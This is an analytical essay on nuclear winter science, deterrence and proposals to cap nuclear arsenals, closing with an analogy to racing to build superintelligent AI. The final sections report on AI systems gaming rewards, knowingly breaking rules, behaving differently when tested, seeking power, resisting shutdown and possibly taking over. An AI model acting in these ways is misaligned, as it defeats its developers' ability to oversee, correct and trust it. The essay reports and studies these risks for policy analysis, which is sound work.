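The Los Alamos argument about concrete cities weakens the hundred-bomb result much more than the prediction of a nuclear winter after a very large war. Toon's team estimated that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons would produce 180 Tg of soot, assuming that each warhead would burn 86.6 square kilometres, or about 380,000 square kilometres altogether. Producing that much soot from that area takes only about 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre. For the 1,000 warheads that fall on the United States, the figure is about 20, which agrees with the American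 surveys. Even if the figure were 20 everywhere and only 28 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere, the war would put more than 40 Tg there. To refute the prediction for a large war, a critic has to show that the smoke would mostly stay low, or that a real war would hit far fewer cities.

The second point has some merit. The 4,400 explosions hit populated areas in nine countries, with almost no overlap. The National Academies suggest a war of 2,000 warheads as the largest case, with a realistic mix of urban and other targets. They think a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. Toon and colleagues reply that military, economic and political targets are usually in cities.

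Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly questioned them. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in a first-strike capability and criticizes their scientists for not working with the civilian researchers. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on nuclear risk, has funded the civilian side through a $4 million research programme, so both camps have funders with an interest in the result. The laboratories' findings also haven't always suited that interest. A 1983 Livermore study found severe cooling, and Wagman's results depended on the fuel. Comparing each camp's assumptions with measurements of cities and smoke is a better test than looking at who funds it, and at present neither camp's assumptions match the measurements very well.

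### The National Academies and the United Nations

Congress ordered the National Academies' review in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, paid for it. The review came out on 25 June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out fallout, and did not link any particular war to a particular outcome.

The National Academies concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how a nuclear war would be fought, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Because the uncertainty builds up at every step, the Academies could not precisely predict the consequences of any war. Their main recommendation was a set of comparison projects in which different models simulate the same wars, as climate scientists already do for global warming. At the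 launch, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

Robock and colleagues read the review as support, writing that scientists no longer need to ask whether nuclear war could have severe environmental effects, only how to model its full course. That is fair if "could" has its ordinary meaning, since the committee did not dispute that enough soot at high altitude would cool the Earth. But it declined to say how much soot would get there. Robock and his co-authors acknowledge this uncertainty in their diagram of the problem, where they mark the behaviour of fuel and fire after an attack on cities as a key unknown.

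Their complaint that officials prefer not to find out is better supported. Another National Academies report, in 2024, found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war cover only the immediate military effects, especially blast and some fallout. According to the Physics Today article, no key federal agency now offers money for research on the wider effects.

The United Nations has started its own study. On 1 November 2024, according to the campaign group UNA-UK, 144 states, including China and eight members of NATO, voted for a resolution to set up an independent scientific panel. Britain, France and Russia voted against. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December. It asks the panel to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, including fallout and the effects on climate, health, farming and the world economy. The United Nations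 says its last broad study of this kind dates from 1988.

The panel has 21 members. On 30 April 2026, during the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it held a consultation in New York with governments, scientists and international organisations (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026). It is scheduled to meet in Geneva from 14 to 18 September 2026 (UNODA calendar, *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*) and to report to the General Assembly in 2027. Three of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty opposed the study, so a clear finding may not persuade them.

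### Deterrence by an uncertain danger

An attacker can weigh the risk of nuclear winter before the fire modellers agree. With the invented values used earlier for a first strike (a gain of 10, and a 5 per cent chance of retaliation causing a loss of 100), the probability of a nuclear winter (*q*) at which an attack is no longer worthwhile depends on how badly the smoke from the attack would harm the attacker (*S*).

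| Harm to the attacker from its own smoke (*S*) | Probability at which the attack stops paying |
|---|---|
| 4 (one bad harvest) | None: the attack pays even if the harm is certain |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 (as bad as retaliation) | 5% |
| 500 | 1% |

If an attacker's advisers think the Los Alamos group is four times as likely to be right as Robock's, and so put *q* at 20 per cent, the attacker should still hold back in all of these cases except the first.

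This works only where both the soot and the harm would be large. Sagan's argument about missile silos relied partly on dust, but today's warheads are smaller, and the National Academies think the dust would probably have little effect compared with the smoke from fires. An attacker that hits silos in open country can therefore assign a much lower *q* than one that burns cities. In a small war, a rich and distant attacker might also suffer no more than a bad harvest. India and Pakistan would fare worse, because their own monsoon fails in the simulations.

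Critics have long argued that the finding is too doubtful to base policy on. According to Ross, Teller did not deny that a nuclear war might cool the Earth, but argued that there were too many unknowns to say how. In 2023, Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, raised with the National Academies committee the older worry that one side might be alone in fearing nuclear winter. He suggested that this fear would affect an open society like the United States but not other nations.

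Whether the critics are right depends on the policy. If a country plans to give up its own weapons and count on nuclear winter to protect it, the doubt is a good reason not to rely on the finding. With *S* at 50, any rival that puts *q* below 20 per cent would expect to gain from a large attack. The disarmed country's safety would depend on its rivals believing the theory. It couldn't check what they believed, and their own weapons scientists might be disputing the theory.

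Taking cities off target lists is worth doing even if the chance of a nuclear winter is small. It rules out little that a government could sensibly want to do, and a one-in-ten chance of starving one's own population is a strong reason for it. The research is also worth funding even if that chance is small. If Los Alamos is right, planners lose a fear that weakens their threats, and if Robock is right, they learn that their plans would ruin the country they are meant to defend.

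The attacker's calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else. Toon's team estimated that the hundred-bomb war would directly kill or injure about 44 million people. If there were one chance in ten that it would also starve a billion, the expected number of famine deaths would be 100 million, more than twice the direct casualties, and most would be in countries that had no part in the war. A regulator would not license a drug that had one chance in ten of killing its users just because studies disagreed about the danger. Someone who wants to risk such a famine should give the people at risk a better justification than that it might not happen.

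## Proposals to cap arsenals at the point of self-harm

If firing more than a certain number of warheads would ruin the country that fires them, the warheads above that number are useless to it, and it could scrap them without waiting for its rivals. Sagan drew roughly this conclusion in 1983, when he called for cuts of more than 90 per cent. After newer climate simulations appeared in 2007, other researchers recalculated the number and reached different answers, partly because they disagreed about whose suffering should set the limit.

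### Self-assured destruction

Robock and Toon (2012) argued in *Self-assured destruction* that a war between Russia and the United States could still cause a nuclear winter after the cuts planned under New START, the arms treaty the two countries signed in 2010. An attack by either side could therefore be suicidal even if the other did not retaliate. Their title adapts the phrase "mutual assured destruction" to this case.

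This is based on a two-sided war with about 4,000 warheads and 150 Tg of soot. A one-sided attack would produce perhaps half as much soot, which still brings Ice Age temperatures in the models, so the conclusion also applies to an unanswered attack if the soot estimates are sound.

Robock and Toon also considered a hundred-bomb war between India and Pakistan, which would use only about 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. They still expected farm output in parts of the United States and China to fall by about 20 per cent for four years and by 10 per cent for a decade. They complained that treaties consider only how many weapons a country needs to destroy the opposing forces, and that planners treat the climate as collateral damage. They wanted treaties to keep cutting arsenals until these effects no longer threaten "the continued survival of the bulk of humanity".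 *Saving Money and Saving the World* urged quick reductions because the weapons are expensive and "cannot be used".

Later writers report their limit as 100 weapons for the whole world. This meets their own test, since most people would survive a war with 100 small bombs. But they also expected a war of exactly that size between India and Pakistan to threaten mass starvation worldwide. And the claim that the weapons "cannot be used" is true only of large arsenals used all at once, because a government can fire two or three warheads without harming its own climate.

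### A safety limit for one country

Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Michigan Technological University, and David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters, asked how many nuclear weapons one country could use before the smoke did unacceptable damage at home. In *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (2018), they made assumptions that mostly favour the attacker, including that every warhead hits its target, no accident or hacker interferes, fallout does not reach the attacker, and nobody retaliates. An attacker that would suffer under these assumptions should suffer more in a real war.

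They first checked whether 100 warheads would be enough to deter the most populous country, which is the hardest case. An earlier study had estimated that 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Chinese cities would kill about 17 million people. They doubled this to 34 million, about 2.5 per cent of the Chinese population, and judged that no rational government would accept such a loss.

Then they estimated the harm to the attacker, choosing the United States because it is rich and has plenty of farmland. Their simulation gives each uncertain quantity a range and combines values drawn from those ranges many times. A rough version with middle values shows how it works for 7,000 warheads, about the size of Russia's stockpile at the time:

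1. NATO countries and Russia contain about 13,500 Tg of burnable material. A full-scale war involves about 85 per cent of it, and the warheads hit about 65 per cent of that, or 7,500 Tg.
2. Roughly half burns quickly, which is 4,000 Tg.
3. About 2 per cent of the burned material becomes soot, which is 80 Tg.
4. Rain soon removes about a sixth of the soot, and about 70 per cent of the rest reaches the stratosphere. That leaves some 45 Tg.
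5. Only one side fires, so the authors halve the total, to a little over 20 Tg.

The full simulation gives an average of 30 Tg. For each degree of cooling, harvests fall by 5 to 50 per cent. The paper assumes that Americans live on stored food and an almost vegan diet, and waste little. It also assumes very severe rationing, in which the people who will eventually starve get no food from the start, so that their share keeps others alive. Any gentler rationing would kill more people in the end.

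The soot estimate for smaller attacks is scaled down from the city-by-city estimate for 7,000 warheads. It assumes that soot grows with the square root of the number of warheads, because an attacker with few weapons would aim them at the most crowded places. A hundred warheads is one-seventieth of 7,000, and the square root of 1/70 is about 0.12, so a 100-warhead attack would produce about 12 per cent as much soot.

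| Warheads exploded abroad | Soot in the stratosphere | Americans expected to starve |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 30 Tg | 5 million |
| 1,000 | 12 Tg | 140,000 |
| 100 | 4 Tg | 0 |

Pearce and Denkenberger proposed a limit of 100 warheads. They noted that 140,000 deaths is nearly 50 times the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States spent more than 7.6 trillion dollars on defence and homeland security in a decade. Going from 1,000 to 7,000 warheads multiplies the attacker's own deaths by almost 40 but probably adds no deterrence. Even using 100 warheads might triple grain prices, and it would put about 5 per cent of Americans in serious danger of going hungry.

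### What the number depends on

The simulation covered only three sizes of attack, and 100 warheads is the largest of the three at which no American starves. It doesn't show whether deaths begin at 150 warheads or at 600.

Pearce and Denkenberger also needed a standard for "unacceptable" damage, and their result depends heavily on the one they chose. The 140,000 deaths amount to about 0.04 per cent of Americans. The United States lost roughly 400,000 people in the Second World War and did not regard that as a reason to have stayed out. To deter China, they relied on a loss of 2.5 per cent, a share some 60 times as large. The harm in the middle row of the table would not stop a president who thought the country's survival was at stake. On these figures, launching a large attack would be a disaster for the United States but would fall well short of destroying it.

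The case against large arsenals looks much stronger for the other nuclear states. In six of the nine, 50 to 80 per cent of the population would starve, and the paper calls it irrational for any of them to keep more than 100 weapons. These deaths result mainly from a different assumption, that a 10 per cent fall in world harvests would end all trade and shut down industry, leaving farmers without fuel, fertilizer or pesticides. Yields would then drop to pre-industrial levels, about 1.5 tonnes of grain per hectare.

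In China, cooling would add much less to the death toll than the collapse of industry. Without industry, the country's 0.083 hectares of arable land per person would yield about 125 kilograms of grain each, enough to keep about 40 per cent of the population alive. Losing another tenth of the harvest to cooling would lower that to 36 per cent. The paper's figures are rounded to the nearest ten, which makes the effect of cooling look larger, with deaths rising from 60 to 70 per cent. For Israel and North Korea, the rounded figures are the same with and without the lost harvest.

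Pearce (2020), in *Nuclear war could be devastating for the U.S*, told general readers that in a nuclear autumn, the milder cooling after a smaller attack, North Korea would lose 60 per cent of its people and Israel 80 per cent. These estimates hold only if trade and industry collapse. The evidence offered for such a collapse is that many countries banned food exports in 2007 and 2008, when world production was less than 1 per cent short. Those bans make a breakdown of the grain trade quite plausible, but they are much weaker evidence that every tractor would stop. The 2018 paper calls a near-total collapse of trade only "conceivable".

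The amount of smoke per warhead could be higher or lower than the study assumed. It assumed that about 70 per cent of the soot left after the first rain reaches the stratosphere, whereas the measurement from the Australian wildfires suggests 28 per cent, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, 7,000 warheads would yield about 12 Tg, which corresponds to 140,000 American deaths in the table. But the study also cites an estimate by Toon, Robock and Turco that the 144 warheads on one American submarine, at 100 kilotons each, could produce 23 Tg. A hundred such warheads would produce about 16 Tg, four times what the model assumes for 100 warheads and more than it assumes for 1,000. A limit on the number of warheads that ignores their yield therefore can't reliably limit smoke.

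An attacker can also raise the limit by preparing for food shortages. Pearce and Denkenberger wrote that extreme measures, such as edible bacteria fed on natural gas and mushrooms grown on trees, could in theory prevent all starvation in the United States. If a government made these preparations, its point of self-harm would move far above 100 weapons, while people in poorer countries would starve as before. Pearce and Denkenberger expected mass starvation in Africa and South Asia even from the 10 per cent shortfall that leaves Americans alive, and a cap based on self-harm doesn't count those deaths.

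### Fifty weapons for the whole world

*Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) proposes limiting nuclear arsenals to avoid the permanent collapse of civilization, which would harm everyone alive and all later generations. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, thought climate models were fairly reliable but that nobody knew how well people would cope with the cold. A mild nuclear winter might bring epidemics and further wars. He argued that even a small chance of permanent collapse is worth avoiding, so the limit should start low and rise only if research rules out the worst cases.

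He put the limit at about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for all countries combined, half the number used in the simulated war between India and Pakistan. The figure is a cautious judgement, and no calculation shows that 50 would be safe and 80 dangerous. At the time, every nuclear state except North Korea had more than 50 weapons.

This leaves perhaps five to ten weapons for each nuclear state. Published estimates of the smallest sufficient deterrent ranged from ten weapons that could survive a first strike to 1,700, and most fell between 100 and 500. Ten for each of nine states would exceed the limit. Baum did not expect governments to give up deterrence, so he looked for other weapons that could deter an enemy without cooling the planet. He wanted a weapon that its owner could announce, that would survive a first strike, and that the enemy could not easily defend against.

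| Weapon | What it threatens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional forces, including missiles that reach any target within an hour | Armies, leaders, selected sites | Slow to cause great damage; radar may mistake the missiles for nuclear ones |
| Neutron bombs exploded about 900 metres up | People, through radiation, with little fire | People can shelter; the owner could explode them lower |
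| Anthrax, ricin and other agents that don't spread from person to person | People | Treaty ban; masks and vaccines |
| Cyberattacks | Power, water and transport systems | Useless once the enemy knows the method; hard to trace |
| Nuclear explosions at least 40 kilometres up | Electrical equipment across a whole country | Little research on how many people would die afterwards |

Baum considered the neutron bombs, the non-contagious biological agents and the high-altitude explosions most promising. The neutron bomb looks weaker on his own figures. Each one kills people within about half a kilometre, an area of 0.8 square kilometres, which is about 16,000 deaths in a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre. Matching the 34 million deaths in Pearce and Denkenberger's hypothetical attack on China would therefore take more than 2,000 bombs. The high-altitude explosion needs only a few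 weapons and burns no cities. But its owner could set the same warhead to explode over a city, and a crew can change the settings after the inspectors leave, so Sagan's objection to promises about targets applies here too.

### The quarrel over biological weapons

The suggestion about anthrax and ricin drew most of the criticism. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such weapons deter badly. Their effects are delayed and depend on the weather and the victims' health, so a government could never be sure how much damage it was threatening. The target country can defend itself with masks, vaccines and drugs. A biological attack also needs surprise, and a state that describes its weapons to make its threat believable reveals which vaccine the enemy should stockpile. Nuclear states could display their missiles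 in the Cold War because seeing a missile does not help an enemy stop it.

Jean Pascal Zanders, an independent disarmament researcher, objected on legal and moral grounds. He opened Arms Control Law's *Nuclear outrage!* (2015) with a parody that proposed using small nuclear bombs to burn out epidemics where they start. He then argued that Baum's idea amounted to repealing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. The treaty bans hostile uses of every pathogen, contagious or not, and its members have made clear that the peaceful purposes it allows do not include deterrence.

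Brett Edwards, of the University of Bath, read Baum more generously. In *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence* (2015), he called Baum's paper a "provocative thought experiment" and noted that it already contained several of the critics' points. He still found it unconvincing, because it gave little weight to the value of a ban with no exceptions and because a retreat from one treaty could weaken others.

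Some critics objected to the whole approach. Foreign Policy In Focus' *What If Nuclear War No Longer Resulted in Nuclear Winter* rejected Baum's view that the security goals of nuclear states must be acknowledged, and called it "downright disturbing" that the limit of 50 might later rise. The second complaint is unfair, since a limit set under uncertainty should change as people learn more.

In *Debate Page* (Baum, 2015), where he collected the replies, Baum conceded that the debate had produced several reasons why biological weapons were "not so promising after all". But his formal answer to the critics, *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk* (Baum, 2015), presents the search for safer deterrents as still worthwhile.

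The critics' arguments don't undermine the limit of 50 itself. But without a good substitute, nuclear states that accepted the limit would have a weaker deterrent than most of them think they need. Baum had acknowledged another drawback: governments might use less destructive weapons more often. He preferred frequent small wars to a rare one from which humanity might never recover, but granted that this would be "small comfort" to the people killed in them.

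### What one state can do alone

The main practical attraction of Pearce and Denkenberger's proposal is that a government can adopt the national limit of 100 weapons by itself, whereas no single government can reduce the world's total to 50 or 100. In 2018 the limit would have required France and China to cut their stockpiles to about a third of their size, Britain to cut its stockpile by more than half, and Russia and the United States to cut theirs by far more.

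Cutting to 100 warheads has considerable benefits for a country even if no one else does the same. It can no longer cause a full nuclear winter, even by accident, and it saves money. But its rival's arsenal remains. On the model's figures, a war in which Russia and the United States each fired 7,000 warheads would produce about 60 Tg of soot. If only the United States had cut to 100, the total would be about 34 Tg. The American cut would remove less than half of the soot, and Americans would still face the rest, along with the Russian warheads.

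The cut must also leave a force that survives a first strike, so Pearce and Denkenberger wanted the 100 warheads on submarines or aircraft. In calculating the deterrent effect, they assumed that all 100 would reach China, but a country that had just suffered a surprise attack would have fewer. If it had spread its 100 warheads over four submarines and only two were at sea, 50 would remain. By the older estimate, those would still kill 17 million people, so the deterrent would be smaller but not negligible. Pearce and Denkenberger left for later research whether missile defences combined with attacks on the remaining forces could make such an arsenal unsafe.

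### Counting the victims of a justified reply

A country that keeps 100 warheads for retaliation must also consider how using them would affect others. Cameron Vega (2023), writing on a Federation of American Scientists fellowship, argued that retaliation in self-defence can be just, but only within limits. In Vega's view, a government should weigh an immediate, all-out reply against the food the world would lose, because a reply would worsen any famine the attack had caused. But Vega also wrote that climate considerations "should not altogether rule out" a nuclear response.

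Counting famine deaths in other countries is a stricter test than self-harm. In Pearce and Denkenberger's model, a reply with 100 warheads adds 4 Tg of soot and starves no Americans. Yet in recent famine studies, about 5 Tg puts a billion or more people elsewhere at risk. A president could pass the self-harm test and still be unable to answer the charge of starving people in other countries, unless the reply was much smaller or avoided cities.

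Vega also described a "soft cap" on the number of high-yield warheads that can explode before causing a global famine. Beyond that point, further warheads add little destruction over the next decade, which weakens the case for having more of them than a rival. Vega acknowledged that counting the victims of the climate effects might make retaliation a weaker threat, but thought the prospect of famine might equally strengthen deterrence, because adversaries would doubt that they could survive a nuclear exchange. Famine can deter adversaries only if they believe it would happen, the difficulty American officials raised in 1985.

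No nuclear state appears to have adopted a limit based on harm to itself or to the climate. Vega noted that the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 doesn't mention the climate or the environment, although the defence strategy published with it treats climate change as a major threat to national security. China and India did keep their arsenals small for years, but they did so because they thought a modest force was enough to deter an attack. By 2023 there was evidence that China was seeking near-parity with the United States and Russia.

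## The argument that racing to build superintelligent AI endangers the racer

A cap on warheads requires a government to give up weapons whose use would hurt it. Some writers on artificial intelligence make a similar argument about *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI system far better than humans at almost every mental task. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to win the race for highly capable general AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Advocates of such a race fear that the first country to succeed could dominate all the others. Critics reply that the AI might also harm the country that built it.

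The parallel with a nuclear first strike runs as follows.

1. A state or company builds a superintelligence before its rivals do.
2. The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject.
3. The builder can neither steer the system against its rivals nor switch it off.
4. The system harms whoever stands in the way of its goals, and the builder has no special protection.
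5. The builder has won the race and is no better off than if it had lost.

Step 4 corresponds to the winds in Sagan's argument, which carry the smoke back to the country that fired. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes two possible results of an American lead. A small lead might grow into unrivalled dominance, or a misaligned system might take over. Which one happens depends on step 2, so the argument is only as strong as the case for expecting misalignment.

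### How an AI could end up with the wrong goals

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this can happen even if nobody builds a malicious machine. Developers train an AI instead of writing its goals into it. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, they reward the system for behaviour they like. The reward is only a proxy for what they want, and a capable system often finds unintended ways to earn it.

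Developers also learn from training what a system does, but very little about why. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, and the difference may appear only after release, when the system meets situations its trainers did not foresee. A system does not need hostile goals to do harm. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a system with a harmless-sounding task might still gather power and resist attempts to shut it down. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants in a valley that an engineer floods for a hydroelectric scheme, without any malice towards them.

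Some of this already happens on a small scale. Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to earn reward, including agents in a 2026 incident described in the next section. Other systems can tell when developers are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. How far this carries over to much more capable systems is disputed. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

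### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to build superintelligence undermine the case for it. They accept advocates' assumptions that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons, and that governments are well informed and put their survival first. They then examine what else follows from those assumptions.

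A system that can defeat any army can also defeat its builder's, so losing control of it would threaten the builder's existence. The speed needed to win the race would also make losing control more likely. If progress were gradual, rivals would see the result coming and copy, steal or sabotage the work before anybody pulled far ahead. A decisive lead therefore requires very fast improvement, perhaps because AI systems are speeding up AI research, and that leaves developers little time to work out how to control each new system. Competition also makes them devote less effort to control. Katzke and Futerman claim only that racing becomes more dangerous as the reason for it gets stronger. They don't estimate how likely the disaster is.

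They add two dangers that remain even if the AI is perfectly obedient. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres first. The builder could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had got, or was close enough to hope to win. In the last case, the race would be too tight for anybody to spend time on safety. The second danger is that the few people in charge of the system would have the means to seize power at home, so a country that raced to protect democracy might lose it as a result of winning the race.

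In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with invented payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 each | State 0, rival 2 |
| **State races** | State 2, rival 0 | 1 each |

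In Katzke and Futerman's model, a state whose rival holds back gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. (Read in the usual order, the table they print gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their explanation requires the reverse.) If the state believes that its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one in nine. They therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, though they admit that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to train such systems on less hardware or on machines spread over many sites.

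The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to believe that its rival was at least as likely to hold back as to race before holding back made sense. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The disagreement is thus about how good it would be to win alone, which depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI.

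Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state that cares only about its own survival would race. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders think dominance is as bad as extinction, they will accept the 10 per cent risk to avoid the 20 per cent one.

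The argument depends mostly on that "if". Suppose China would be exactly as careful, with the same 10 per cent risk of losing control. Racing is then the better choice only if Chinese dominance would be at least 44 per cent as bad as losing control. McMahan's argument about Soviet domination depended on the same kind of ratio. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, made a similar comparison when some scientists feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

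In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model how the decision to race depends on what states believe. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. If both think the catastrophe terrible enough compared with the prize, each pauses whatever the other does. If both think it mild, they race. Between these extremes, each pauses if it trusts the other to do so. Pausing makes sense in more cases when winning brings less of an advantage, and when states are less sure how much capability superintelligence requires.

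### Teams that trade safety for speed

In an older model, developers who all want to avoid disaster can still cause one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

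A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know how capable they or their rivals are. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5, where each expects 0.25. They stop there because a team that cut its safety to 0.4 would expect only 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all victories are now disasters,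 so each team's expected payoff is half what it was under complete safety.

In general, when the teams don't know anyone's capability, they settle at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

| Teams (*n*) | Most that capability can add (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
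| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Mergers between teams reduce the danger, as does anything that makes a rival's success easier to accept. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real developers and the model assumes that every step towards safety slows a team down.

In the model, if the two teams in the first row knew each other's capabilities exactly, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who can see that the other team is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. The inspections that Katzke and Futerman want would mostly avoid this problem if they established whether a project exists without revealing how far along each competitor is.

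### How far the comparison with nuclear winter goes

The security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compare AI with nuclear winter in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024). They were responding to a 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They think the statement encourages people to imagine a single sudden catastrophe. They prefer to see AI as a disruption that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways, as the effects of a nuclear winter would. They cite disinformation, political polarization and fake media as disruption that has already begun.

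That is a useful correction, but Sagan made a different point about first strikes, that the attacker would be among the victims. Writers who make that point about AI tend to use other images. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who describe competing powers' gambles on superintelligence as global Russian roulette and compare the officials who might accept such a gamble to those who said "Better dead than Red" in the Cold War.

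The parallel is weakest on how much the builder's care matters. Smoke harms the country that launched the attack however competent its officers are. An AI's goals depend at least partly on how its developers train and test it, so a builder can hope to be the one who gets it right. A nuclear planner can also limit the harm by choosing smaller warheads and avoiding cities, but he can work out roughly how much that helps, while an AI developer doesn't know how much care is enough.

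The prize is also different. A nuclear attacker gains little by ruining its rival, but a safe superintelligence might bring medical cures and great wealth as well as power. In the formula used for a first strike, the attacker expects *G* − *rR* − *qS*, and it keeps its gain *G* even if a nuclear winter follows. An AI builder gets the prize only if the system is safe, so, leaving retaliation aside, it expects

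(1 − *q*)*G* − *qS*

where *q* is the probability that it loses control and *S* is the harm this does to the builder. With *G* at 10 and *S* at 50, as before, racing stops paying when *q* passes 17 per cent. With *G* at 100, it goes on paying until *q* reaches 67 per cent. Someone who thinks that losing control would end the human race will set *S* much higher, and with *G* at 100 and *S* at 1,000 the limit falls to 9 per cent. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the race because they value the prize differently.

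Sagan also used Russian roulette to explain why doubts about nuclear winter shouldn't reassure anyone. He said nobody knows how many of the revolver's six chambers are loaded, and it is hard to see why a player should behave very differently with one loaded chamber than with five. His argument works because the player wins nothing by surviving. An AI developer who expects a huge prize might accept one loaded chamber and refuse five, so the probability of disaster matters much more for AI.

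This risk is also much harder to estimate than the risk of nuclear winter. The dispute over nuclear winter concerns things that scientists can measure, such as the fuel in a city block and the height of a smoke plume, even if they haven't measured them well enough. No superintelligence exists yet to measure. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. The typical estimate of the chance of extinction in these surveys is often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents see at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome that bad or nearly so. The respondents are informed, but none of them has seen such a machine. AI researchers can experiment on weaker systems, whereas fire modellers can't burn a city to test their predictions. But an AI system that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

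A nuclear attacker could also try to stay below the climatic threshold, and a government could similarly limit the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the ordinary wish to lead in technology. A country can seek that lead by building systems for medicine, industry or defence that stay well short of superhuman general ability. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level of ability begins, and Sagan faced the same uncertainty about the climatic threshold.

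### If a rival will build it anyway

A supporter of racing can accept all this and still argue that someone careful should build superintelligence first. If China builds a misaligned superintelligence, Americans will suffer as much as if they had built it themselves, so holding back alone doesn't protect them. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that Roussel and colleagues cite, says that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It points to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

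Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" so that it could use part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. When the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to complete safety. A team that is 0.1 ahead takes almost no precautions, while one that is 0.8 ahead takes most of them.

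To illustrate what must be true for the reply to work, suppose an American project has a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its AI and a Chinese one has a 30 per cent risk.

- If the United States holds back and China is 90 per cent likely to go ahead, the risk is 27 per cent. Building first looks better.
- If China is only 20 per cent likely to go ahead, the risk is 6 per cent, and holding back is better.
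- If the United States builds first but China still goes ahead afterwards, with the same 90 per cent likelihood and the same carelessness, the chance of at least one disaster is about 34 per cent. That is worse than holding back.

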